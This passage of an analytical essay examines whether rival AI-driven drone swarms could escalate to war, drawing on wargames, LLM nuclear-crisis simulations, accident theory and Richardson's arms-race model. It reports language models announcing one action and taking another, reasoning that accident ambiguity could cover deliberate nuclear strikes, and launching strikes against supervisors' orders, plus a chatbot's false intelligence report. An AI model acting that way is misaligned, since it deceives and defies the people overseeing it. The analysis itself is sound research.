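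In early 2023 the researchers recruited 29 people with at least ten years of experience in national security. Each player helped to lead Green State, whose ally Orange State had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons. The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same information, except that only one group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities. The other group knew that Purple had AI, but not how much or how Purple was using it.

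The experiment therefore varied exactly what secrecy would hide, at least at the level of governments. It ran for three rounds:

- In a political crisis, players chose three responses from a menu of 24. The two groups didn't differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose or in how severe the responses were.
- After Purple carried out limited strikes on Orange, players chose a military response and a part of Purple's forces to target. Again there was no significant difference between the groups.
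- After Purple attacked Green and Orange widely, the players who didn't know about Purple's AI hit back significantly harder, though still without nuclear weapons. The informed group kept to limited strikes.

The groups also gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation in the second and third rounds. In discussion, the uninformed players argued for "escalating to de-escalate", and CSIS interprets their stronger response as a way to offset what they didn't know. Their doubts may have affected their choices as early as the first round, when about 60 per cent of those choices were mid-strength moves that could test Purple's capabilities and resolve, compared with 36 per cent in the informed group.

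This is only weak evidence that secrecy makes war worse once it has started but does little to start it. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups, and only one was significant. If each comparison had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false positive, at least one would turn up about 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). The other comparisons could easily have missed real differences because the groups were small. If the players split evenly, each group had only 14 or 15 people, so the groups' rates on a yes-or-no choice would have to differ by about 50 percentage points for a standard test to detect the difference reliably.

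The researchers also scripted all of Purple's moves to lead the players through escalating stages. This made the two groups comparable, but Purple never responded to anything Green did, so the game couldn't have produced a spiral. The AI in the scenario mainly helped governments gather information and make decisions. The results therefore bear on how officials in the strait might act if they knew little about the other side's software, not on what the two swarms would do.

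### Language models as rival leaders

Language models can play both sides of a simulated crisis, responding to each other without human players. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

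Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, much like two swarms that act on the same reading before either detects the other's correction. Each model had access to what the other had announced and done in earlier turns.

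The models chose from 30 options described in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a hidden score between −95 and 1,000. All-out conventional war scored 100, a first limited nuclear strike 450, and a nuclear threat against major cities 850.

#### Forecasts that failed near the deadline

On average, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's move were off by 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne's discussion presents these as figures for games without a deadline, but the detailed results give the same figures for the whole tournament. The figures therefore can't show how much worse the forecasts became under time pressure.

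The averages are also hard to interpret because the steps on the scale are uneven. A difference of 85 points is almost enough to go from a formal protest, at 3, to strikes deep inside enemy territory, at 90, but it is less than the single step from 850 to 950. The large misses are more informative. Between 6 and 11 per cent of each model's forecasts were at least 200 points too low.

Some of the models' worst forecasting errors came just before a deadline. In one game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear escalation but carried out only conventional operations. Gemini cited this pattern of empty threats and forecast all-out conventional war (escalation level 100), but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes (725). In another game, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn. It forecast a nuclear demonstration (250), but GPT-5.2 threatened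 major cities (850) and won.

Gemini and Claude had the same problem as northern analysts who have watched southern drones only in peacetime. They had learned a real pattern, but it didn't cover the situation that mattered. The same model behaved differently when it was about to lose, even though nobody had installed a secret wartime mode.

Against other models, GPT-5.2 won six of eight games with a deadline and none of four without one. If the deadline had made no difference, all six wins would have fallen in the deadline games by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. But the deadline games also had more alarming scenarios. In one, players were told that whichever side struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario.

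#### Rules that rewarded escalation

At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight concessions available. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. The scoring may partly explain it, because the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The most extreme nuclear threats also gained much less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon.

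A model that made a concession would usually have lost ground under these rules. Real governments can also lose ground by conceding, but they would have to live with the consequences of a nuclear war, whereas a player here could win the game with a nuclear attack. The high rate of nuclear use is therefore weak evidence of how often real crises would turn nuclear. Comparisons between games are more useful because every game used the same scoring.

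#### Accidents only one side knew about

Payne also built accidents into the game. Each time a model chose an action at the nuclear level, which began with nuclear warnings at 125, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. At 10 per cent per action, the chance of at least one accident in 20 such actions is 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). In the tournament, 86 per cent of games had at least one.

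All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation (950 in one and the nuclear campaign at 725 in the other), and an accident then raised it to all-out war.

The harm an accident could do depended on how far the crisis had already gone. Three steps up from a nuclear warning at 125 is a direct nuclear threat at 350, before any weapon has gone off, but the same climb from 725 leads to all-out war. If the same holds in the strait, a motor fault that would pass unnoticed on a quiet day could be disastrous after a week of skirmishes.

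The side that had an accident could say so publicly, but some models reasoned that staying ambiguous could help them. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Claude reasoned that another accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move. If governments think this way too, a rival has good reason to doubt any claim that a shot was a malfunction, even when the claim is true.

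The accidents in Payne's simulations only ever made actions more escalatory. Real faults also make weapons miss, stall or fall into the sea, so a realistic mix of faults would probably have produced fewer accidental escalations.

#### Did trust make things worse?

Payne also reports that conflict sped up when both sides found each other credible, meaning that each expected the other to do what it said. This would be an important result for the strait, because it would suggest that two governments could understand each other well and still fight. It rests on the three games in which a model played itself:

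| Game | Credibility of both sides | Deadline | First nuclear-level move | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | No | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | No | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Yes | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The two copies of Claude escalated quickly. But the two copies of GPT-5.2 were just as credible to each other, and neither went beyond a nuclear warning in 40 turns. The pair with low credibility reached the nuclear level first. The games also used different scenarios, so even the Claude and GPT-5.2 results aren't directly comparable.

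These games show that credibility neither always causes conflict nor always prevents it. A side can be credible in its threats or in its restraint. Against other models in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was credible mainly in its restraint, and its opponents exploited this.

#### From leaders to weapons

Payne notes that 21 games are too few for robust statistics on every finding. Newer models have since replaced all three that took part. A bigger limitation is that a simulated president differs from a weapon. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning and could choose anything from sanctions to nuclear war. A drone's software converts sensor readings into course changes, signals and shots, perhaps many times a second, and has no option to impose sanctions.

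Researchers also doubt how well language models stand in for real leaders. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared them with 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis, and according to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe found that an AI playing Russia in a NATO crisis game set in the Arctic was poor at modelling leaders' psychology and volatile decisions. For the strait, though, it matters more whether the models resemble weapon software, which a comparison with human experts can't establish.

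### Earlier models, and attempts to calm them

Payne's work follows a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, described in Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Rivera and colleagues tested five language models. In each simulation, a single model played eight countries for 14 days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All the models escalated at first, and their later jumps in escalation followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human feedback, escalated the most.

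Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note, though, that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions appeared as occasional outliers in most of the models. They also cite a 2025 study of 12 newer models, in which Xu and colleagues found that better reasoning didn't remove the risk and that models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders.

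Elbaum and Panter tested whether simple changes could reduce the escalation. They reran the neutral version of the 2024 game, which begins without an invasion or a cyberattack, using a small model called Mistral-7B. They varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. Separately, they added a short instruction that made the model write down private thoughts before acting, either about balancing its goals against the risks or about ways to de-escalate. Each score below is an average over ten simulations, with higher scores meaning more escalation.

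| Version | Average escalation score per country | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, original instructions | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Told to plan for goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Told to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result shows that escalation in these games isn't a fixed trait of a model, but they tested only one model, and it still escalated somewhat under every version. Because all eight countries received the same change at the same time, the experiment can't show what happens when one country makes its software less prone to escalate and its rival doesn't, the choice either government in the strait would face.

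Details that an outsider can't see can also greatly change a model's behaviour. Adding the instruction to consider de-escalation, which took fewer than 50 words in instructions of about 1,800, cut the average score by more than half. A rival with a complete copy of the model's weights could still badly misjudge its behaviour if it didn't know about those words.

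## When could an unforeseen exchange between machines grow into a wider war?

Two swarms can shoot each other down without starting a war. The clash spreads only if people, or automated systems following pre-set rules, respond with more force than the swarms carry.

### From a false cue to a bigger order

Suppose that during a crisis in the strait, a northern drone swerves because of a motor fault. The movement is ambiguous, and the southern software automatically opens fire. Northern officials interpret the shots as a deliberate attack. The northern government might then escalate by ordering a missile strike on the southern drone base, or a standing rule might already allow local commanders to launch one after any loss of aircraft.

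A clash between swarms grows only if an ambiguous movement draws fire, officials read the shooting as deliberate, and they answer with a bigger strike. Suppose the swarms make 1,000 ambiguous movements in a month and one in 100 draws fire, which makes ten shootings. If officials read one shooting in five as deliberate and answer one in ten of those with a bigger strike, the expected number of bigger strikes is 0.2. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one is about 18 per cent.

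A crisis could make escalation much more likely, because nervous governments may set their software to fire more readily, and to suspect intent and retaliate more often. If each of those three rates doubles in this invented example, the expected number of bigger strikes rises eightfold to 1.6, and the chance of at least one rises to about 80 per cent.

In the crisis that Altmann and Sauer imagine, the software has a fraction of a second to react to a sign of attack. That sign might be sun glint that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side or a malfunction. The software can evade, or counter-attack because drones that wait may never get to fire.

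Whether a counter-attack makes sense depends on which losses the designers count. Suppose the north would lose 20 drones by waiting if the attack is real, and five in a pointless skirmish by firing if it isn't. If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, firing loses fewer drones on average when 20*p* > 5(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 20 per cent. But a mistaken shot might also start a war. If the designers treat that risk as equivalent to losing 2,000 drones, the threshold rises to 99 per cent. Software that protects the swarm well can therefore create a risk of war that the government would consider reckless. Trials against decoys won't expose the problem, because firing on a decoy doesn't risk starting a war.

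If two swarms destroy each other, the fighting can continue only if someone sends more weapons. Altmann and Sauer say less about this stage, but they suggest one reason a government might do so. Small drones could attack the antennas, sensors or air intakes that nuclear forces depend on, and that possibility would make a nuclear-armed rival more nervous, even if the attacker had little hope of disarming it. A firefight beside a base for missile submarines could look like the start of a disarming strike, whereas one over open water would give a government little reason to fear for its nuclear weapons.

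A preset rule can also escalate a conflict without a new decision by national leaders. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter, a Cold War Soviet system. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets that broadcast the order to strike. Researchers disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

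### Accidents that nobody can design out

Scharre uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to explain why the first shot might happen. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts can affect one another in ways nobody anticipated, and tight coupling lets a failure spread before anyone can contain it.

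The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. A pressure-release valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one, and they made some wrong corrections in the meantime.

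An officer supervising a swarm would be in a similar position. A stop button helps only once the officer realises that something has gone wrong, and the enemy controls half of the system. Scharre adds that everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, whereas an opponent in war hides information, forces the other side to act quickly and looks for ways to make its weapons fail.

Scharre's account of the US fighter that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 shows how small mistakes can combine. After the loss of the British Tornado, the batteries stayed on standby to prevent automatic firing. One of them then displayed an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. But the battery was in automatic-fire mode, so the switch to "ready" allowed it to fire, which the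 operator either didn't know or had forgotten. Army investigators never established why the interceptor hit the fighter. If the aircraft had belonged to a hostile state, its government would have found this sequence of events hard to believe.

The theory is weak as a forecast because it doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. If one encounter in 10,000 ends in an accidental shooting, two swarms that meet once a week will have an accident about every 190 years. Twenty pairs of swarms that meet every day will have one about every 500 days. Both rates fit the claim that accidents are bound to happen eventually, but a government would treat them very differently. Scharre acknowledges that designers often cannot estimate the rate in advance.

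Perrow's theory also leaves room for people to limit the damage. The Patriot operators failed to prevent two mistaken engagements, but Scharre notes that they regained control once they understood that something was wrong. A fully autonomous battery might have kept repeating the mistake that killed the British crew. In the strait, an operator who is too slow to stop the first shot may still stop later ones, which could decide whether a government sees the exchange as an accident or an offensive.

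### What a pause allowed in 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had in fact registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

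A hypothetical example shows the value of this judgement. Suppose that on a dangerous day there is a 1 per cent chance of a real attack, that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. If the alarm sounds, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the attack is real (0.0099 against 0.00099). Now suppose that only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The odds fall by a factor of 50, to 0.2 to 1, or about a 17 per cent chance of a real attack, so the alarm is probably false.

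The political background matters just as much. On a quiet day, when the chance of attack is 1 in 100,000, the same alarm would be false about 99 per cent of the time, even before anyone counted the missiles. A drone that detects only movement and heat cannot take that background into account unless its designers supply it.

Designers could write Petrov's reasoning into a program, for example as a rule to disregard any launch of fewer than 20 missiles. But they would have to anticipate the situation, and a rival who learned the rule could launch 19. Petrov worked out the objection on the spot, without such a rule.

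It is less clear that Petrov prevented a war. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Scharre is more cautious, because nobody knows how Petrov's superiors would have responded to a report of an attack. They might have doubted it too.

Altmann and Sauer list other false alarms, including one in which someone accidentally fed a training tape into an early-warning system. In each case people checked again and held back. They had time because missiles would have taken at least ten minutes to arrive and bombers would have taken hours. If two drones 500 metres apart close at 100 metres a second, people have only five seconds to check and hold back.

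#### Two alert systems that watch each other

Petrov's false signal came from nature, but in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, also from 1983, the political scientist Paul Bracken was concerned with the true signals that the superpowers sent each other. If the United States put its forces on alert as a precaution, Soviet sensors would detect this and Soviet commanders might raise their own alert. American sensors would then detect the Soviet alert, which would seem to confirm the original fear. Bracken compared the danger with the mobilisations that preceded the First World War.

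Bracken's account of two coupled warning systems is an earlier form of the argument about rival algorithms. Both systems could work correctly while the forces moved closer to war. The main difference is that Bracken's loop included people, who could decline to take the next step, while software that controls a swarm can complete many rounds of action and reaction before anyone has that chance.

The Cold War did not end in the spiral that Bracken feared, which is some evidence that people can handle such loops. But the record is too short to prove that the risk was small. Suppose there were ten serious false alarms. Even if each had a 26 per cent chance of causing a war, the chance of getting through all ten without a war would still have been about 5 per cent (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

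### Why war has no referee

Stock exchanges can halt trading automatically instead of relying on slow human judgement. Scharre reports that they do so a handful of times on an average day. On one day in August 2015, they did so more than 1,000 times. A firm can tolerate a halt because its competitors have to stop too.

"In war, there is no arbiter to call 'time out'", Scharre writes. Altmann and Sauer likewise note that international politics has no authority above states to enforce shared rules. A referee over the strait would need to see what both swarms were doing and be able to stop both at once. Each government would have to let this outsider switch off its weapons during a crisis and trust that the outsider could switch off the enemy's too. Foreign governments or the United Nations can press for a ceasefire, but diplomacy takes hours or days.

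Each side can pause its own weapons. If both pause, neither loses any, but a side that pauses alone will lose some if the other really is attacking. Suppose 30 southern drones each destroy a northern drone every 20 seconds on average, or 1.5 a second in total. If only the north stops fighting for five seconds, the length of the trading pause in the 2010 flash crash, it loses seven or eight drones.

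Asking the other side what is happening may not help. Scharre points out that in 1983 the Soviets could have called the Pentagon on a hotline, but the Pentagon would have denied an attack whether or not it had launched one.

### The sceptics' case

#### Will militaries field weapons they cannot control?

Horowitz observes that militaries are often conservative about adopting new capabilities. Commanders have a selfish reason to be careful, since an unpredictable weapon may hit their own troops. Altmann and Sauer, who want a ban, concede that the danger of very fast friendly fire gives militaries an incentive to keep people involved in decision-making. If both navies require an operator to approve each shot, the automatic exchange over the strait cannot continue past the first hostile movement.

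The usual argument for letting machines decide when to fire is that they react faster than people. Suppose a northern and a southern swarm each have 30 drones, and each drone carries one missile with a 60 per cent chance of destroying its target. If the north's missiles arrive before the south can react, they destroy about 18 drones. The remaining 12 southern drones then destroy about seven northern ones. A side that waits a few seconds for a human decision could therefore lose 18 drones instead of seven.

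According to Altmann and Sauer, Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things that move faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider. Such caution lasts only as long as each side believes the other is also being cautious.

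However, the advantage of firing first depends on the southern drones having no time to reply. If the northern missiles take a minute to arrive, southern operators can approve a counter-attack before they lose anything, and both sides end up with heavy losses. The pressure to let weapons fire without human approval is therefore strongest for those that meet at close range or move very fast. The advantage of firing first is a poor argument for letting a slow patrol drone open fire on its own.

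Horowitz also gives a reason to doubt that militaries will be cautious at the right time. New technologies often go through a "hype period", when users overestimate a system and stop looking for errors. Later, users can distrust a system that has become reliable. If militaries follow this pattern, they may delegate too much to the first generation of autonomous weapons, when they have the least experience with them.

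#### Does a secure nuclear force prevent escalation?

A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Horowitz argues that the more confident a government is in this capability, the less likely it is to automate its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. It can wait and check whether an alarm is real before deciding how to respond, because its retaliatory force would survive an attack. The Soviet Perimeter system seems to fit the theory, since such a system appeals mainly to leaders who fear that an attack would destroy their ability to give orders. Horowitz adds that there is not yet enough evidence to test how AI affects stability.

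This is a strong objection to the claim that a drone clash would end in nuclear war. Horowitz notes that France, China, Britain and the United States have also all said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. The objection is weaker against the claim that a clash could start a conventional war. A swarm caught unprepared may be unable to strike back, so its designers must still choose between firing early and losing it. A government that feels safe from nuclear attack may also be more willing to fight a limited war, an idea strategists call the stability-instability paradox.

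#### Control before the weapon is launched

In *Redefining Human Control*, a 2018 report for the US defence research organisation CNA, Larry Lewis argued that critics pay too much attention to the moment of firing. People also decide where to send a weapon, what it may attack and when it must return, and they gather intelligence and review what happened afterwards. On this view, the wider process can keep a weapon under human control even when it selects its own target.

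Decisions of this kind could do a lot to contain a clash. A northern commander can keep the swarm away from southern ships, load only a few missiles, or withhold permission to fire while a crisis lasts, and none of these steps requires anyone to react in five seconds.

But each side makes these decisions separately, before the encounter, and may not know what the other has decided. The wider process can also cause the problem. In 2003, people had written the broad criteria that classed a British aircraft as a missile, and people had left a Patriot battery in automatic-fire mode. In a crisis, commanders also have a reason to loosen the restrictions, because a swarm that isn't allowed to shoot is easy to destroy. So the wider process is a real safeguard against a large accident, but it is least reliable during a crisis, when governments need it more than usual.

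#### Losing machines instead of people

Governments may find it easier to overlook the loss of a drone than the death of a pilot. After Iran shot down a US surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that the expected 150 deaths would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. His decision would have been much harder to defend if Iran had killed a crew.

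An autonomous weapon could also wait longer than a soldier before returning fire, if its designers set a high threshold for firing. Altmann and Sauer report that proponents of these weapons argue machines can delay because they feel no fear and have no instinct for self-preservation. That argument does not apply to a swarm designed to preserve itself, because its software has the same effect as the instinct.

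Altmann and Sauer argue that states may also use uncrewed systems where they would have hesitated to send people, because they have less to lose. Suppose two navies with crewed aircraft have two clashes a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of spreading. The expected number of wider conflicts is 0.2 a year. If drones cut the chance to 2 per cent but the navies now have 20 clashes a year, the expected number doubles to 0.4. Drones reduce the expected number of wider conflicts only if the risk per clash falls by a larger factor than the number of clashes rises.

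Nobody has good figures for either factor. The 2019 case supports the sceptics, but players in RAND's wargame responded to attacks on uncrewed aircraft by sinking a crewed submarine. After a single incident, restraint is probably easier if only machines were lost. That effect may weaken if the losses continue or leave a base or fleet undefended.

### The Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded

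In spring 2026, a chatbot's error brought US forces close to a confrontation with China. During the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated through the US military, with a warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

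Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

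Four sources told CNN the military had moved towards intercepting the ship. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Officials did not examine the report more closely until shortly before the planned operation, when they discovered the chatbot's role and its mistake. One source called the report entirely false and said it had almost started a war.

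CNN relied on anonymous sources, and the US government has not confirmed the story. According to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026), a defence official said the Pentagon was committed to rigorously verifying intelligence, but declined to discuss specific reports or alleged plans. As of the following day, Beijing had not commented or indicated whether it had known about the plan.

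If the account is right, a human check worked, but very late. Several people must have handled the report before anyone questioned it, probably partly because the standard format made a chatbot's guess look like the documents that commanders normally trust. If three reviewers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of catching an error, only one error in eight gets past all three. But if they all trust the format, they catch or miss the same errors, and half get through.

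Officials told CNN that the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before commanders act on it. One source said the mistake that officials caught was not the only such error. The public heard about this one through leaks after it was caught, so the case can't show how often such checks fail.

The case is also poor evidence about machines that provoke each other. The Chinese ship was not reacting to the United States, and no Chinese algorithm took part. The chatbot controlled no weapon, and people planned the interception. They had time to check because cargo ships are slow and a boarding takes a while to organise. There would be no such time in a clash between rival swarms. The source's remark about a war also assumes that China would have responded to the boarding with force.

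The incident is more informative about what governments might do after a clash. If two swarms fought over the strait, analysts on each side would have to decide quickly whether the shooting was deliberate, and some would probably ask a chatbot. A false answer in a convincing format could persuade a government that an accident was an attack. Having time saved the operation in the Middle East, but it would help here only if someone used it to check the original evidence.

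### What keeps a local exchange local

The most useful barrier to a wider war is preventing the swarms from triggering more powerful forces. If the northern drones can trigger only their own missiles, a runaway exchange ends when the missiles are gone. That limit disappears if a standing rule requires a strike on a base in response to lost drones, or if software sends a swarm's classification of hostile intent directly to ships or missile batteries. A government can maintain the limit on its own, without knowing anything about the other side's code, by requiring a senior official to make a new decision before any larger force joins in.

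That official needs time. Swarms that stay 10 kilometres apart have 100 seconds before they meet at a closing speed of 100 metres a second, while swarms 500 metres apart have five. A hundred seconds is enough for an operator to notice a motor fault and hold fire, but not for a government to consult its ministers. Ministers have time to confer when little depends on an immediate response. If the south has lost only eight drones, it can wait until the next day to respond. It has much less freedom to wait if the drones were all that protected a crewed ship, or if the fighting has damaged a radar that warns of nuclear attack.

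When a government responds, the size of its response matters in the same way as a swarm's response ratio. The exchange soon fades if each government answers a loss with half as much damage, but if each answers with one and a half times as much, the two sides will be looking for targets other than drones within a few rounds. Officials can choose the smaller response even when they can't explain what the machines did, but they are less likely to do so if their public has seen footage of the fight or if they believe the other side is about to strike again.

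## Does secrecy about algorithms make arms-race stability harder to assess?

Two drone swarms can be part of an arms race even if they never fight. If the north buys more drones because the south has, and the south responds by buying more, both governments may end up with larger, more expensive fleets and be no safer. Secret software makes it harder to judge whether this race will level off, because it makes it harder to find out how strong each side is now and how much each builds in response to the other.

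### What a rival can count

Warships take years to build, and rivals can watch the shipyards. Before the First World War, Britain's response to other navies was also fairly predictable, because its policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two largest combined (Smith, 2020, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*). A foreign planner could count the British ships and estimate how many more Britain would build.

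Inspectors have little to count, because autonomy can be just a software setting. Altmann and Sauer add that an owner could change the software back within minutes of an inspection. A secret autonomous weapons programme also leaves fewer physical traces than a secret nuclear one, because it needs no ores or centrifuges and a state can buy many of the components on the civilian market.

Suppose the south has 200 drones and installs an update that makes each one as effective as two. This would shift the military balance as much as adding 200 drones overnight, but northern satellite images would still show only 200.

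A count can also make a force look stronger than it is. The Uran-9 combat vehicle that Russia sent to Syria struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away, and its sensors and weapons were useless while it was moving, according to Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields*. Judging it by its guns and armour would have meant overrating it. The vehicle was remotely controlled, but failures in autonomous software can be just as hard to see.

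Official policy is not much easier to follow. Since the Pentagon has changed its targeting doctrine without announcing it, Chinese analysts who rely on public documents can't be sure they are reading the current rules. American and Chinese leaders agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, which Horowitz takes as a sign that both countries want to avoid an inadvertent war. But neither government can learn from that agreement how much autonomy the other is giving its drones.

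### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race has one equation for each side:

d*x*/d*t* = *ay* − *mx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *bx* − *ny* + *h*

Here *x* is the north's level of arms, *y* is the south's, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The number *a* is how strongly the north reacts to southern arms, and *m* is how strongly the north's existing arms slow further building, which Richardson called fatigue. The constant *g* represents grievances, such as a territorial claim, that would lead the north to arm even if the south had no arms. The southern equivalents are *b*, *n* and *h*. In this section, *a* and *b* describe purchases over years, not the movements of drones in flight.

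Suppose the south permanently adds 100 drones. The north builds until fatigue balances the extra threat, which takes 100*a*/*m* drones. The south then adds *b*/*n* drones for each of those. Each full round multiplies the increase by *ab*/*mn*, so the additions shrink and the race settles if *mn* is greater than *ab*. If *ab* is greater, the additions keep growing.

Let *m* and *n* both be 0.5 per year, and let *a* be 0.4. The product *mn* is 0.25. If *b* is also 0.4, *ab* is 0.16, which is below *mn*, and the race is stable. If *b* is 0.8, *ab* is 0.32, which is above *mn*, and the race escalates without limit. The threshold is *b* = 0.625, because 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.25.

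The table shows the southern fleet if both sides start with no drones and grievances alone would make each add 100 a year.

| South's reaction (*b*) | After 3 years | After 10 years | After 30 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 260 | 630 | 950 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 320 | 1,050 | 2,870 | 11,000 |
| 0.8 | 380 | 1,690 | 11,300 | No limit |

If secrecy leaves *b* anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8, a northern assessor can't tell whether the race is stable or a runaway. If every value in that range were equally likely, the chance of a runaway would be 44 per cent. Even an estimate of 0.6 that was accurate to within 5 per cent would allow values on both sides of the threshold. A finding of stability might not be very reassuring either, since the race in the middle row levels off only at 11,000 southern drones.

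The value of *b* depends on southern officials, so the north could have a complete copy of the drones' code and still not know it. But secret software makes *b* harder to measure. Suppose the south responds to 100 extra northern drones by adding 40 drones within a year and improving its software by the equivalent of another 40. The true value of *b* is 0.8, but a northern analyst who counts only airframes would measure 0.4 and report that the race is stable.

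Counting drones doesn't solve this, because the count misses improvements in software. If the north counts 260 southern drones after three years, the figure matches the stable race in the top row. But if better software has made each drone 50% more effective, the south's force is equivalent to about 390 of the original drones, which is close to the bottom row.

Secrecy affects the stability of the race only if it changes how much the two governments build. If the south announced that its *b* was 0.8, outsiders could easily assess the race, but it would still run away. The race would settle with a secret *b* of 0.4, though no outsider could be sure that it would. Some of Payne's simulated leaders also showed that understanding a rival doesn't guarantee calm in a crisis.

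### How far to trust the model

Richardson wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", but a government can think about its response and decide not to match its rival.

Smith regards the model's vagueness as both a strength and a weakness. Richardson never settled what *x* and *y* measure, and researchers have used military spending, warheads and even hostility. Fatigue could mean exhaustion, bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a country moves towards a target. Spending is an especially poor measure for software, because a state can copy a better algorithm to a thousand drones for almost nothing.

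The evidence for the model is also thin. Richardson tested it on the spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, as in a runaway race. But spending can also grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, such as pressure from an arms industry, or because both sides are reacting to a third country. According to Smith, most surveys find only limited evidence that such equations describe real military spending over time. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Autonomous weapons might similarly disrupt a pattern that analysts had measured for earlier weapons.

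The basic equations don't include a budget limit. The south would probably run into one long before it owned 11,300 drones, and Smith notes that a runaway race could end in bankruptcy instead of war.

They also cover only two countries, and three can have a runaway arms race even if every pair among them is stable. Suppose each country has a fatigue of 0.5 and reacts to each rival at 0.3. If two of them arm equally, the reaction of 0.3 is less than the fatigue of 0.5, so their arms levels settle. With three, each reacts to two rivals at a combined 0.6, which exceeds 0.5, so their arms levels keep growing.

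A more basic objection is that Richardson's approach may not suit software. Smith cites an argument by the economists Brito and Intriligator that the approach fails for technologies with increasing returns, where each addition is worth more than the last. Such a race may have several equilibria, some with few weapons and some with many. Good software plausibly works this way, because an expensive algorithm becomes more worthwhile with every drone that can run it. Richardson's model is still useful for showing how small an error can change whether a race is judged stable, but it can't forecast how many drones anyone will build.

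### How secrecy could speed up a race

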